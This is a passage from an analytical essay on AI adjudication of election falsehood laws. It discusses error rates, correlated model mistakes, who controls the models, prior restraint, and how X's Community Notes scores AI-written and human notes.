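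The share of a system's flags that are correct depends heavily on how many of the claims it judges are false. In the GPT-5.4 mini test, about 91 percent of the PolitiFact claims were false or mostly false, so about 95 percent of the model's flags were correct even though it wrongly flagged almost half of the true claims. With the same error rates on the million posts, fewer than 4 percent of its flags would be correct. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the true claims PolitiFact checks tend to be ones that sounded doubtful, and most ordinary posts would be easier to clear. A test on claims chosen by fact-checkers therefore gives little idea of how a system would perform on everything people post.

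A system that checks only what people question would do much better. Wack and Warren found that, of the questioned posts Grok rated either true or false, it rated 51.4 percent true. If about half of such posts are false, a system that is right 95 percent of the time would be correct in about 95 percent of its flags. This estimate is uncertain because it relies on Grok's own verdicts, though Perplexity agreed with about 80 percent or more of them in a sample. Ohio's commission also judged only what people complained about, but 82 percent of its cases about candidates ended without a finding against the speaker, so complaints are not always a good filter.

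A platform must therefore choose between flagging many more true posts and letting its users, or a candidate's supporters, decide which posts it checks. Mistakes can also affect people other than the speaker. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) found that people change their beliefs in response to AI fact-checks even when the checks are wrong.

### Who decides what counts as correct?

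The calculation assumes someone knows which posts are false. In most of these tests, "correct" means the model gave the same answer as a fact-checker. If PolitiFact had rated the Driehaus billboard, its reviewers would have had to choose a meaning for "taxpayer-funded". A model that used the other meaning would be marked wrong, however good its reasons.

Wilde and colleagues asked specialists with fact-checking experience to judge whether claims in AI-written news answers were true or false. The experts agreed only moderately, scoring 0.39 on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Most disagreements were about how strictly to judge. For example, one claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy problem, and experts could reasonably differ on whether the evidence supported "most". The researchers also told the experts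 to mark a claim true unless the evidence clearly contradicted it. Under a stricter rule, some of the same claims would have been marked false.

Senior fact-checkers then reviewed more than 200 cases in which the AI judge had called a claim false and the experts had called it true. In 60 percent of them, the judge was right or had found a real ambiguity. In one case, a claim that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile program had expired was inaccurate because some remained. Including the flags the experts had already accepted, about 85 percent of the judge's flags were correct or defensible, so the raw score had understated its accuracy. But "defensible" is a low standard for punishing a speaker, who may have done nothing wrong if her own reading is also defensible.

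Disputed labels also limit how precisely a test can measure a system's accuracy. If the reference labels wrongly called 5 percent of true posts false, a perfect system would appear to miss about 5 percent of false posts when true and false posts were equally common, and far more when false posts were rare. Researchers couldn't use those labels to show that a real system wrongly flags only one true post in a thousand. They could measure accuracy more precisely with claims that an official record settles, such as polling dates and roll-call votes, because the labels for such claims would rarely be disputed.

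## Does an AI adjudicator answer the courts' objections?

Replacing Ohio's commissioners with a capable model would fix the delay that troubled the Sixth Circuit and would probably reduce wrong rulings about matters of record. It would not answer the objection that voters should judge political truth, and it would create problems that the seven-member commission never had. These are inferences from the election cases, which bind governments but not private companies.

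### Errors that repeat

Accuracy is the easiest argument to make for AI. A model can read the whole Affordable Care Act for every complaint without tiring. A model has already roughly matched fact-checkers on political posts, so it is reasonable to expect models to become more accurate than commissions on claims that a document can settle. The law professor Cary Coglianese argues more generally that government by algorithm promises more accurate decisions, though perhaps less empathetic ones.

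A mistake in software can also be corrected for everyone at once, unlike a commissioner's habits of mind. *Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008), which examined automated decisions by American agencies, describes a fault in Colorado's benefits software that may have applied unlawful income and asset limits to breast cancer patients on Medicaid. Correcting that fault would protect every later applicant.

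Until someone finds it, though, a fault in a model does more damage than a commissioner's error could. An Ohio panel that misread "taxpayer-funded" would have wronged one group, and a different panel might have read the phrase the other way a month later. A model that misreads it will flag every post and leaflet that uses the phrase. Citron also explains why such faults can last. Under the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), American courts decide how much procedure an agency must provide partly by weighing the procedure's cost against its value. Expert testimony on how a system reaches its decisions costs far more than a single hearing seems to justify, so a court would probably not require it, even if it could prevent thousands of errors.

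An agency might try to guard against this by having several copies of a model vote on each claim. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) suggests that this would help very little. It set up markets in which ten agents built on the same model bet on the answers to 50 questions, and measured how strongly their errors were correlated. If ρ is the average correlation between two agents' errors, then *N* agents are equivalent to *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) independent ones. The correlation was about 0.68, so the ten agents were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Together they got 67.6 percent of the questions right, no better than the 70.2 percent a single agent got.

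Models from different companies make a better panel, but they also share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice tests. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. As models become better judges, a second model may therefore become a weaker check on the first. The paper also found that a model grading others overrates those less accurate than itself, because it marks their mistakes as correct whenever it shares them. A model hearing an appeal from another model would likewise uphold the mistakes they share.

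These figures may overstate how alike the models' errors are. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, but some of that comes from the events themselves. Three forecasters who all sensibly gave unpredictable events a 50 percent chance would have perfectly correlated errors on them. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argues that how much excess agreement a researcher finds depends on how much agreement she would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions she compares. Random choice is also a low baseline for the multiple-choice tests, since people and models are both more likely to pick some wrong answers than others. And the leading models in Lenz's test often disagreed with one another.

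Shared errors may leave a speaker with nowhere else to publish. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which up to 20 employers each picked a model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 employers, about 20 percent of applicants got no interview, compared with about 0.3 percent if the employers had ranked applicants at random. Some of those applicants were presumably weak, so shared mistakes do not explain the whole gap. Still, if one platform flags a campaign's true claim, the campaign could reasonably expect other platforms to flag it too.

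A human reviewer is a better check than a second model if she really reviews the case. Citron found that hearing officers tend to presume that a computer is right, which is known as automation bias. She cites studies showing that people scrutinize a system more closely after training about this bias, and she would also require officers to explain in detail how far they relied on the machine. Those rules are sensible for a few hundred hearings a year, but a reviewer who has to clear thousands of flags a day will not have time to follow them.

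An AI adjudicator would be less likely to rule wrongly on something like a roll-call vote. But each mistake it did make would affect far more speakers, a danger the courts in the election cases never had to consider.

### Who controls the model

A model has no personal stake in an election, and outsiders can test it for bias. Coglianese suggests that algorithms might, for mathematical reasons, be "more faithful agents of democratic institutions" than human officials. But that faithfulness also has a drawback when the objection is to the people giving the orders, as Johnson's partly was in *Rickert*.

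The people who control a model can also change it without telling anyone. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks for such changes every two weeks by asking models to repeat Wikipedia passages about 421 social issues and recording when they refuse. Refusals were rare overall, between 1.2 and 3.9 percent depending on the model, but they shifted over time. GPT-4.1 began refusing much more material about Israel in August 2025. In early September, GPT-5 began refusing material about medication abortion, at about the time that Texas legislators passed a bill exposing people who mail abortion drugs to lawsuits. Dai and colleagues treat the timing as a reason to investigate, not as proof of a connection. Refusing to repeat a passage is different from judging it false, but a company that can change a model's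 refusals without an announcement can also change its verdicts that way.

In China the influence comes from the government. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of the Chinese model DeepSeek, describes rules that require AI services to conform to state ideology and that bar politically sensitive content. Dai and colleagues found, as they expected, that DeepSeek refused topics sensitive in China at high rates while OpenAI's systems did not.

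*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) discusses at length how political interests might capture an institution that rules on truth. It proposes requiring AI systems to avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that an AI of the time should have recognized as unacceptably likely to be false. Some bodies would certify systems, and others would rule on challenged statements. The rules would not cover human speech, so if a platform's model wrongly labeled a campaign's post false, only the label could break them.

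Evans and colleagues see a risk of creating Orwell's Ministry of Truth, the same comparison Kennedy made in *Alvarez*. In a politicized field, they write, someone might appoint sympathetic judges, human or AI, to the body that decides what is true. Later rulings would build on the early ones, either by citing them as precedent or because the body relied on AI systems it had approved as truthful, so an early slant could last for a long time. Even an honest body could entrench its early mistakes this way.

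Evans and colleagues tentatively suggest that the evaluating body base its rulings on outside evidence and not on its own precedents. In their view, AI systems should be free to state almost any opinion with a suitable caveat, such as a warning that the body would probably consider the next statement false. They would treat a ban on some opinions, whatever the caveat, as a sign that things were going wrong. They also suggest having several evaluating bodies, or a decentralized one modeled on Wikipedia, so that no single group could control the verdicts. They concede that more bodies would raise the chance that someone captures at least one. That would matter a great deal if any one body's verdict were enough to take down a post.

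Given the later research on shared errors, five bodies using five companies' models would still tend to make the same honest mistakes, though they would be much harder to capture than one. Using several judges therefore addresses the courts' worry about self-interest better than their worry about error.

Using a model to rule on complaints removes the personal stake of the individual adjudicator. But whoever chooses, instructs and updates the model has as large a stake as the Washington governor who appointed the commissioners, and that stake may be harder to see.

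### The right to decide

A model that never made a mistake would answer only the judges whose objection relied on voters being good at telling truth from falsehood. Beam wrote that citizens can discern the truth for themselves, "not an ALJ behind doors" (an ALJ is an administrative law judge). A model that any citizen could question would at least not decide in private.

Accuracy does not answer the objection that the decision belongs to voters. In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt argue that writers on automated decisions often confuse a system's merits with its right to decide, treating it as legitimate because the public accepts it or because it is fair, accurate, expert or efficient. They turn to philosophical accounts of the legitimacy of states, which base it on consent, on public reason (justifying power by reasons that people with different outlooks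 could accept) or on democratic authorization.

None of these would help an AI elections commission much. A platform's users consent to its rules, at least on paper, but a campaign cannot opt out of its state's law. Public reason might support a ruling on whether Driehaus voted for the Act, because everyone accepts the roll call, but not a ruling on what "taxpayer-funded" means, because the two sides disagree about that. Democratic authorization is the most promising, because a legislature could vote to adopt the system. But elected legislatures passed all the laws in these cases, and neither Washington's voters nor its legislators could suspend the First Amendment.

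Automation may even weaken an agency's existing authority. In *The Automated Administrative State*, Calo and Citron (2021) argue that agencies owe their power to their expertise and ability to adapt, and that they give up both when they hand decisions to machines. Calo and Citron would let agencies adopt only tools that strengthen both. The argument applies better to Minnesota, whose administrative law judges were trained to weigh evidence, than to Ohio, whose commissioners were party nominees. In either state, an agency that simply passed on a vendor's verdict would have trouble explaining why anyone should defer to the agency.

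Under the courts' reasoning, the problem arises when the state acts on a judgment about what is true. A voter who asks a chatbot whether a billboard is accurate still decides for herself. If a state punishes speakers based on a model's judgment, the courts' objection applies just as it would without AI.

### The cost of a flag

The citizens' group in the chilling example gave up a leaflet worth $500 to it because of a 10 percent chance of a $10,000 complaint. Suppose it could post the same text on a network that checks every post, and that the text is contentious enough to have a 30 percent chance of being wrongly flagged. If a flag costs the group $50 in lost attention and time spent appealing, the expected cost is $15. The group would therefore post the text, even though a wrongful flag is three times as likely as the complaint was.

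The result can go the other way for people with less to gain. Someone who values sharing that post at $1 stays silent even at a 5 percent chance of a flag, because the expected cost is $2.50. Ohio's procedure rarely affected such people because nobody filed complaints about them.

The small costs also add up. At $10,000 each, the 420 Ohio complaints that ended without a finding would have cost speakers $4.2 million over ten years. The system in the earlier example wrongly flagged 49,000 true posts out of a million it checked. At $50 each, those errors would cost $2.45 million, so the system would pass Ohio's ten-year total before it had checked two million posts. The dollar figures are invented, but they would have to be wrong by a large factor to change the pattern.

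Penalties for repeated flags change the calculation again. Suppose a platform suspends an account after three flags and wrongly flags 5 percent of true posts. A campaign that publishes 100 true posts has an 88 percent chance of being suspended. If the platform wrongly flags only 1 percent, the chance falls to 8 percent. Both figures assume that errors are independent. Since a model tends to repeat its mistakes, a campaign that keeps posting about a subject the model often gets wrong would have a higher chance of suspension than this, and other campaigns would have a lower one.

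If a platform shows a post to fewer people without telling its author, she does not have to defend it and may not be deterred from posting. Strictly speaking, that is not a chilling effect, since she has spoken, but some of her audience still loses the post, and she has no reason to appeal a penalty she does not know about. Once users learn that a platform does this, anyone whose post does badly may suspect it, and some will avoid politics as a result. Llansó, van Hoboken and colleagues (2020) argue in *Artificial Intelligence, Content Moderation, and Freedom of Expression* that government regulation of ranking algorithms threatens free speech about as much as outright removal does and needs comparable safeguards, partly because outsiders can see so little of how ranking works.

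A hidden rating of the speaker would be worse than a hidden rating of a post, because it would affect everything she posts on the platform. In *The Scored Society*, Citron and Pasquale (2014) warned that automated scoring of individuals can turn biased and arbitrary data into scores that look authoritative. They called for people to have a meaningful chance to challenge their scores and for regulators to test the scoring systems. European law requires platforms to tell users when they reduce a post's reach, but American law has no general equivalent.

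AI therefore reduces the burden on the few speakers whom the old laws affected most, provided that a flag is easy to deal with and has no further consequences. It also adds a small burden for many more speakers. If a flag can lead to a state investigation, the old burdens return, and speakers are much more likely to face them.

### Knowing the rule in advance

With an AI adjudicator, Dawn O'Brien could have submitted her picture of Hawaii's governor and read the verdict before deciding whether to post it. If the state had promised to enforce the law only according to the verdicts of that version of the model, she would have had clearer notice than almost any speech law provides.

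By checking a finished advertisement, a speaker would learn the verdict on that advertisement, but she would still not know the rule. She needs the rule to plan a campaign, because she has to know what she may say next week about an event that has not happened yet.

Publishing an AI adjudicator's instructions discloses only part of the rule it applies. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann and Turk, 2026) argues that a written policy in a prompt cannot completely govern what a model does, and that this will remain true as models improve. The full rule is the combination of the prompt and the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. A company can replace either overnight. Dai and colleagues detected changes in model refusals in 2025 only because they were asking the same questions every two weeks.

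Citron saw an earlier version of this problem in ordinary software. Programmers altered rules as they translated them into code, and neither the public nor the courts could review the changes. Colorado's system asked food stamp applicants whether they were beggars, which she thought arguably amounted to a new rule. She proposed that agencies publish their source code and keep audit trails recording the facts and rules behind each decision. Publishing a language model's weights would let anyone run the same version, but reading them would not reveal a rule. An audit trail could record the model's version, its instructions and the evidence it retrieved, but not the rule it applied, because nobody wrote one down.

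She also distinguished rules, which settle an outcome in advance, from standards, which leave room for judgment. She argued that agencies should automate decisions where consistency matters more than discretion, but not decisions that depend on open-ended terms. Software in 2008 could not apply a standard, but a language model can, and it will readily output a judgment on whether a video is "reasonably likely" to harm a candidate's electoral prospects. Her reason for caution still applies, because standards are supposed to make decision makers state and defend their choices, and a model's numerical score can leave those choices unstated.

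An open model also makes it easier to reword a lie until it passes. An agency could keep the model secret to prevent this, but speakers would then lose the advance notice that made the model attractive. So AI weakens the vagueness objection if the agency freezes one version for the whole campaign, lets everyone consult it and accepts some evasion. If the agency hides the model or updates it at will, speakers would know less about what is prohibited than they did under Ohio's statute, which they could read.

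### Verdicts in seconds

A model that ruled in a minute would meet Cole's objections to the timing of Ohio's process, though slowness was not the law's only fault. The model would need no preliminary finding, and voters would have its verdict in time to use it.

A faster verdict comes closer to a prior restraint, a government order that stops speech before the public receives it. When the government punishes speech afterward, people have already heard it and can judge whether the penalty is fair. American courts have been especially hostile to prior restraints since 1931, when the Supreme Court overturned an order that had closed a Minnesota newspaper for publishing scandal. In *Bantam Books*, the case about Rhode Island's book commission, the Court said there is a heavy presumption against any system of prior restraint. Stras objected to the advance court orders in Minnesota's voting law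 on similar grounds.

When an automated filter judges a post and prevents it from appearing, Llansó and colleagues write, that is "the very definition of prior restraint". They accept that people generally welcome such screening for malware, spam and images of child abuse, but warn against extending the same logic to other speech. They also object that engineers evaluate a filter by its overall performance, while the law of fundamental rights is concerned with whether it treated each individual correctly. A filter can perform well overall and still treat thousands of people wrongly.

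Llansó and colleagues concluded that the law should never require platforms to filter, or make their legal immunity depend on filtering. Supporters of mandatory filters had argued that once good tools exist, a platform that refuses to use them is negligent. Llansó and colleagues replied that installing filters without regard to the harm they do could also be negligence. They preferred that platforms use filters voluntarily, with notice and appeals.

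Part of this argument is out of date. In 2020 they called automated moderation "neither reliable nor effective", when GPT-2, a predecessor of today's chatbots, was a notable language model. Systems that can follow an argument and check a source are far better than the keyword filters and classifiers they described. But the point about prior restraint does not depend on reliability, since a censor who reads every manuscript carefully is still a censor. A system that costs almost nothing to run also removes the practical limit on how much a state can screen.

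Others raised the same objection as lawmakers turned to filters. Bloch-Wehba (2020), in *Automation in Moderation*, examined proposals in Europe and elsewhere to have platforms block defamation, copyright infringement and terrorist speech before anyone saw it. In Britain, Open Rights Group's *Legal Advice on Prior Restraint Provisions in the Online Safety Bill* objected that the bill did not require platforms to notify people whose posts they had blocked or give them reasons. Vargas (2025), in *The digital prior restraints*, notes that academics, internet pioneers and the United Nations' special rapporteur on free expression have also objected to upload filters. *Free Speech Is a Triangle*, by the law professor Jack Balkin, places the problem in a wider pattern in which governments press the companies that carry speech, and the companies then suppress other people's words.

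A private platform that filters by its own choice is not subject to the rule against prior restraint. The law professor Enrique Armijo argues that such filtering is protected speech, so government may not regulate it and users have no free speech claim against the platform. He still thinks that filtering before publication works much like government censorship, because users get no notice and no reasons they could understand, and he expects it to block too much lawful speech. He proposes giving users many of the procedural rights that the First Amendment would require of a government. If he is right that the state may not regulate moderation, users would presumably get those rights only if companies chose to grant them.

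AI could speed up the first ruling on a post but not the judge's ruling, which matters most under the Constitution. In 1965 the Supreme Court allowed a state to review films before their release only if the censor carried the burden of proof and went promptly to a judge. A state AI system would presumably need at least those safeguards. If the model ruled at nine in the evening on the day before an election, a judge could hardly hear both sides before the polls opened. The state would have to either leave the post up until the hearing, which gives up the advantage of speed, or block it based on the model's ruling alone.

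| Objection | What AI offers | What remains | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials misjudge facts that a record can settle | Wider reading, steady application | Disputed meanings, missing evidence | Reduced |
| One mistake harms many speakers | A single repair corrects every later case | The error reaches everyone until someone finds it, and rival models may share it | Made worse |
| The judge has a stake in the result | No seat to defend, and outsiders can test it | Little, for an individual ruling | Reduced |
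| Whoever controls the judge has a stake | Written instructions, if published | Choice of model, sources and updates | Unchanged |
| The judgment belongs to voters | Nothing that bears on the point | The whole objection | Unchanged |
| Answering a complaint is ruinously expensive | A cheap, quick check | Old costs return if a flag starts a case | Reduced |
| Lawful speakers hold back or lose their audience | Less fear for the few whom rivals used to target | Small costs for a great many people, and hidden penalties | Made worse |
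| Speakers cannot tell what the law forbids | Anyone can test a statement first | No readable rule, and unannounced changes | Reduced if one public version stays fixed; otherwise made worse |
| The first ruling comes after the vote | A verdict in seconds | Appeals still take time | Met |
| The state stops speech before the public hears it | Nothing | Screening becomes cheap enough to cover everything | Made worse |

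## Can AI correct falsehoods without suppressing them?

When Judge Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck down AB 2839, the state's law against election deepfakes, he pointed to correction tools as a less restrictive option. The plaintiffs' expert had testified that "Community Notes and Grok are already . . . scalable solutions being adopted", and Mendez found that the state had offered no substantial evidence that such alternatives would not work.

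Mendez described Community Notes and Grok as tools that "crowdsource identification and labeling". That fits Community Notes, which lets users of X attach corrections to one another's posts, but not Grok, whose answers come from one company's model. He found only that California, with the evidence it had gathered by August 2025, had not shown that the tools don't work well. A state defending a new law could bring newer evidence. Anyone designing such a system needs to know whether its corrections are right and reach voters in time.

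### How a note reaches the public

Any contributor to the program can propose a note on a post. According to X's guide for developers, a note submitted by software can have at most 280 characters and must link to a source. Other contributors then rate it helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. An early version of the system recommended a note if 84 percent of its ratings were favorable, a rule that a coordinated group could exploit. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues built the replacement while working for Twitter, as X was then called, and described it in *Birdwatch* (2022).

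The replacement looks for approval from people who usually disagree. It predicts every rating with one equation:

predicted rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

Here *μ* is how readily raters in general call notes helpful, and *i*ᵤ is how lenient this rater is. The rater's viewpoint, *f*ᵤ, and the note's slant, *f*ₙ, are positions on a single scale, so their product is positive when they lean the same way and negative when they lean opposite ways. The software infers viewpoints from past ratings, and in practice they closely match the political left and right. The note's score, *i*ₙ, is the approval that neither leniency nor shared viewpoint explains.

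The software chooses the values that best fit millions of ratings, counting "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. It also penalizes large values, with a penalty five times as heavy on the score as on the viewpoint terms. The software therefore credits a note with general helpfulness only for the support that viewpoint cannot explain.

According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), X shows a note under a post if the note scores at least 0.40, has a slant of less than 0.5 in either direction, and passes some further checks. X marks notes that score −0.08 or lower as unhelpful, and notes that score in between wait for more ratings. X locks a note's status after two weeks.

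Laprevotte also shows that the penalty on the score works like adding about nine ratings of zero to every note. If *r* is a note's average rating after subtracting general tendency, leniency and viewpoint, and *k* is its number of ratings, the score is *r* × *k* / (*k* + 8.97).

In an invented example, contributors propose three notes on a post that repeats the slogan about Driehaus. All raters are equally lenient, *μ* is 0.2, and each rater's viewpoint is either 0.8 or −0.8. Eighty percent of each note's raters mark it "helpful", so its average rating minus *μ* is 0.60.

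| Note | Who rated it helpful | Part due to shared viewpoint | Score | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 of 10 raters on each side | 0 | 0.60 × 20 / 28.97 = 0.41 | Yes |
| B | All 16 on one side, none of 4 on the other | 0.29 | 0.31 × 20 / 28.97 = 0.21 | No |
| C | 4 of 5 raters on each side | 0 | 0.60 × 10 / 18.97 = 0.32 | No |

A simple vote would treat A and B alike. C has the same balanced support as A but too few ratings, and would need 18 ratings of the same kind to appear.

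The score measures approval across viewpoints, not truth, so a mistaken note could pass if both camps like it, and an accurate one could fail if one camp resents it. The 2022 version also dropped raters who had agreed with the provisional results less than 66 percent of the time, so people who often disagreed with the consensus could lose their say in it. This and similar filters removed about half of all raters.

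Where researchers have checked, though, approved notes have tended to be accurate. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that one study of notes about COVID-19 vaccines found 97 percent of them entirely accurate. But that study covered a subject with good medical evidence, and it appeared before X let AI write notes.

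### Software writes, people vote

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed that people and language models both write notes but only people rate them. X accepted its first AI writer under that arrangement on September 2, 2025. Soon afterward, eight AI accounts were writing 5 to 10 percent of the notes the public saw each day, according to a Tow Center count in the Columbia Journalism Review. By June 2026, X's own AI system, Community Writer, alone accounted for 52 percent.

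Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes for X's parent company, describe how the system works. Users flag a post for checking with a request button or by asking Grok whether it is true. One model picks the posts most likely to earn a published note. Two versions of Grok then search the web and X and draft notes, and other models reject drafts that raters seem unlikely to approve or whose sources do not match the images in the post. After submission, the software tracks the ratings and deletes poorly rated notes, sometimes after only three votes.

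Outside developers can run their own AI writers. A new writer must first submit 50 test notes, and X checks whether the links work and whether the notes are free of abuse and address the claim without adding opinions. X then sets the writer's daily quota based on its percentage of helpful notes minus its percentage of unhelpful ones. A writer at 10 percent may submit 50 notes a day, while one at 20 percent may submit 500.

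This has increased the supply of corrections. The number of notes published each day rose by 86 percent in about the first year. In June 2026, 42 percent of the posts with a published note had no proposal from a human writer.

Miller and colleagues say that users, "not the platform or an AI", control what appears in this system. Users do control the final vote, but software now chooses many of the posts that raters consider and drops corrections it expects them to reject. DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, reports that X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate the program. Indicator found that AI writers favor certain languages and topics because of how their operators set them up. X has published the Community Writer's code and the notes data, so outsiders can look for a slant, but they cannot vote for a note that nobody has submitted.

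*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* compared 1,614 notes by its AI writer with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters all rated the AI notes more favorably on average, though the difference was smallest among right-leaning raters. X still published only 13 percent of the AI notes, compared with 18 percent of the human ones, partly because AI writers got access to a post only after enough users had flagged it. Their notes therefore usually came after the human ones and collected fewer ratings. Among raters who had judged every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, at 0.21 compared with 0.18.

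These ratings show that the notes seemed neutral and well sourced, not that they were correct. The AI writer also had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, which the deepfake laws cover.

### Few notes, and late ones

Laprevotte reports that X publishes about 9 percent of proposed notes, on average 26 hours after the post, and cites an earlier finding that 91 percent of posts with a proposed note never show one. *Asking Grok* (2026) found that X published a larger share, 18.8 percent, of the notes written on posts that users had asked Grok about.

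Now that AI writes notes, the shortage is of raters rather than authors. In June 2026, 54 percent of the undecided notes had fewer than 10 ratings, roughly the minimum needed for publication. Laprevotte identified 529,847 notes that had met every requirement except the score. About a third of them would have passed if they had kept getting ratings of the same kind, but 44 percent of the older ones got no ratings from established raters after the first day.

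Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its support is stronger, on every measure, than that of several notes X has already published. On 857,256 past notes, this rule would have published 35,945 additional notes, which a broader sample of raters judged about as good as the ones only X's rule published. It would have helped much less with delay, since notes that both rules published would have appeared a median of 0.9 hours sooner.

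Delay matters because a note can affect only people who see the post after the note appears. Studies of X cited by Miller and colleagues found that reposts fell by 46 percent once a note appeared, and that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62 percent on average. But notes have historically appeared after about 80 percent of a post's engagement. If a note removes 46 to 62 percent of the remaining 20 percent, it reduces total engagement by only 9 to 12 percent. This rough estimate helps explain why the program's gradual rollout produced only limited overall reductions in engagement with misinformation.

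The 2026 midterm elections were a harder test than the vaccine study. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found that 93.1 percent of the false election claims it examined on X had no Community Note, including claims promoted by X's owner, Elon Musk, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). Wack and Warren found a similar shortfall in posts that users had asked Grok to check, with notes on 7.0 percent of those Grok judged false and 1.6 percent of those it judged true. Raters were therefore choosing roughly the right posts but adding notes to few of them.

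Meta's system did not obviously do better. It had published only 6 percent of proposed notes, and Meta concluded that it was too slow and too easy to manipulate to expand to more countries. *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren't always fact checks* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reviewed how the system performed in the first national vote since Meta dropped fact-checkers in the United States. As the title indicates, users put notes on politicians' posts, but some notes did not check facts.

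A state could use these figures to argue that voluntary correction fails, which California could not prove in 2025. It would still have to address the other alternatives Mendez listed, such as defamation suits, and AB 2839's one-sided wording, which better evidence about corrections would not fix.

AI can speed up the drafting of notes. When the Community Writer and someone else both proposed notes on a post, the Community Writer was first 60 percent of the time. But people still have to rate the notes, and on the night before an election a note may not collect enough ratings until the polls have closed. Grok's replies take about a minute and avoid that wait because nobody rates them.

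### What readers do with a correction

Wojcik and colleagues tested notes on people who had no part in the program. In their main survey in April 2022, 15,935 Twitter users saw misleading posts, some with a note and some without. The minimum score for these notes was lower than the score required for publication. People who saw a note selected by the algorithm were about 26 percent less likely to agree with the post's main claim, and the effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. In a separate experiment during ordinary use of Twitter, people who saw notes were 25 to 34 percent less likely to like or repost the posts.

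In the survey, notes changed whether people agreed with a post's claim but hardly changed whether they called the post accurate. Wojcik and colleagues suspected that some readers accepted the correction and still felt that the post reflected a larger truth. A voter could similarly learn how the Affordable Care Act handled abortion payments and still regard the slogan "taxpayer-funded abortion" as a fair description of it.

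Verdicts that go straight from a model to the reader have done less well. In a 2024 experiment by DeVerna and colleagues, Americans judged political headlines, some shown with ChatGPT's fact-checks. ChatGPT correctly identified 90 percent of the false headlines, but on average its checks did not help people tell true headlines from false ones, while fact-checks by people did. Its mistakes misled readers, who became less likely to believe true headlines it had labeled false and more likely to believe false headlines it had labeled uncertain.

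That was an early version of ChatGPT. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but readers still tend to believe the ones that remain. Renault and colleagues found in a survey experiment that checks by Grok and Perplexity changed readers' beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in other research. But when readers knew a check came from Grok, Republicans and Democrats responded to it differently.

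These experiments make a good case for the human vote. A wrong verdict from Grok reaches whoever asked for it, but the public sees a wrong note only if people who usually disagree approve it. Nobody has directly measured how many errors raters catch in AI-written notes. Those notes have passed through software trained to predict what raters will approve, so their errors may be harder for raters to spot than a careless human author's.

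### Claims that divide the raters

Requiring agreement across viewpoints protects speakers from a hostile majority, but it may also leave a false claim uncorrected if one side is committed to it. DiResta, who has studied election rumors for several election cycles, writes that the belief that elections are rigged has become "MAGA catechism". A note correcting that belief needs support from some of the people who hold it or from others whose ratings place them on the same side.

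Community Notes shows a note only when raters who usually disagree find it helpful. Courts would probably have less trouble with this rule than with Ohio's commission, which could find a violation by majority vote. But the rule makes Community Notes weakest on the lies that election falsehood laws were meant to stop.

Placing viewpoints on a single scale causes another difficulty. X has kept to one scale to avoid fitting noise, according to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), which tests whether a second is needed. The dispute over the Driehaus billboard did not split neatly between left and right, because both Driehaus and the Susan B. Anthony List opposed abortion. A model with one scale could count agreement between two factions of the same party as agreement across a real divide, or miss a divide that mattered.

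The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, raised this problem for countries where religion, language, ethnicity and politics divide people in different ways. There, a note could win approval from several majority groups while misrepresenting a minority. The Board's *Community Notes* advises Meta to be extremely cautious in such countries. It also recommends withholding the program before and during major elections where there are serious risks to political institutions that Meta's safeguards cannot contain.

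Organized groups can also exploit the vote. In simulations cited by Laprevotte, a coordinated 5 to 20 percent of raters could keep helpful notes from appearing. Other research found that accounts with carefully chosen voting records could fake agreement across party lines. Campaigns would have reason to try both in the last week of a race, and AI would make it cheaper to run the accounts. Suppressing a correction this way is harder to trace than filing a complaint was in Ohio, where the complainant was publicly known.

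### When a note costs the speaker

A note leaves the post in place, but if reposts fall by nearly half, the writer loses part of her audience, much as she would if the platform had quietly shown the post to fewer people. Unlike with a quiet reduction, she can see the reason and argue with it. Misleading posts that got notes also had about twice the odds of being deleted by their authors, according to research cited by Miller and colleagues. Deletion is a good result when the post is false, but a mistaken note can lead someone to delete a true statement out of embarrassment or to avoid an argument.

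Some notes also appear on posts whose main claim nobody disputes. Of the published notes on posts that Grok had judged true, 37.4 percent dealt with framing, missing context, outdated information or minor details. Such a note may help readers, but it also signals a problem with a post that Nevada's ethics commission might have called truthful but misleading.

Corrections probably do little to deter most speakers. A 2026 study found no detectable drop in users' misleading posts after Community Notes had corrected them. This makes notes a disappointing remedy, but it suggests that they do not frighten people as an Ohio complaint could. The finding is weaker evidence about cautious speakers, who may already have posted little about politics.

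### When the state orders the label

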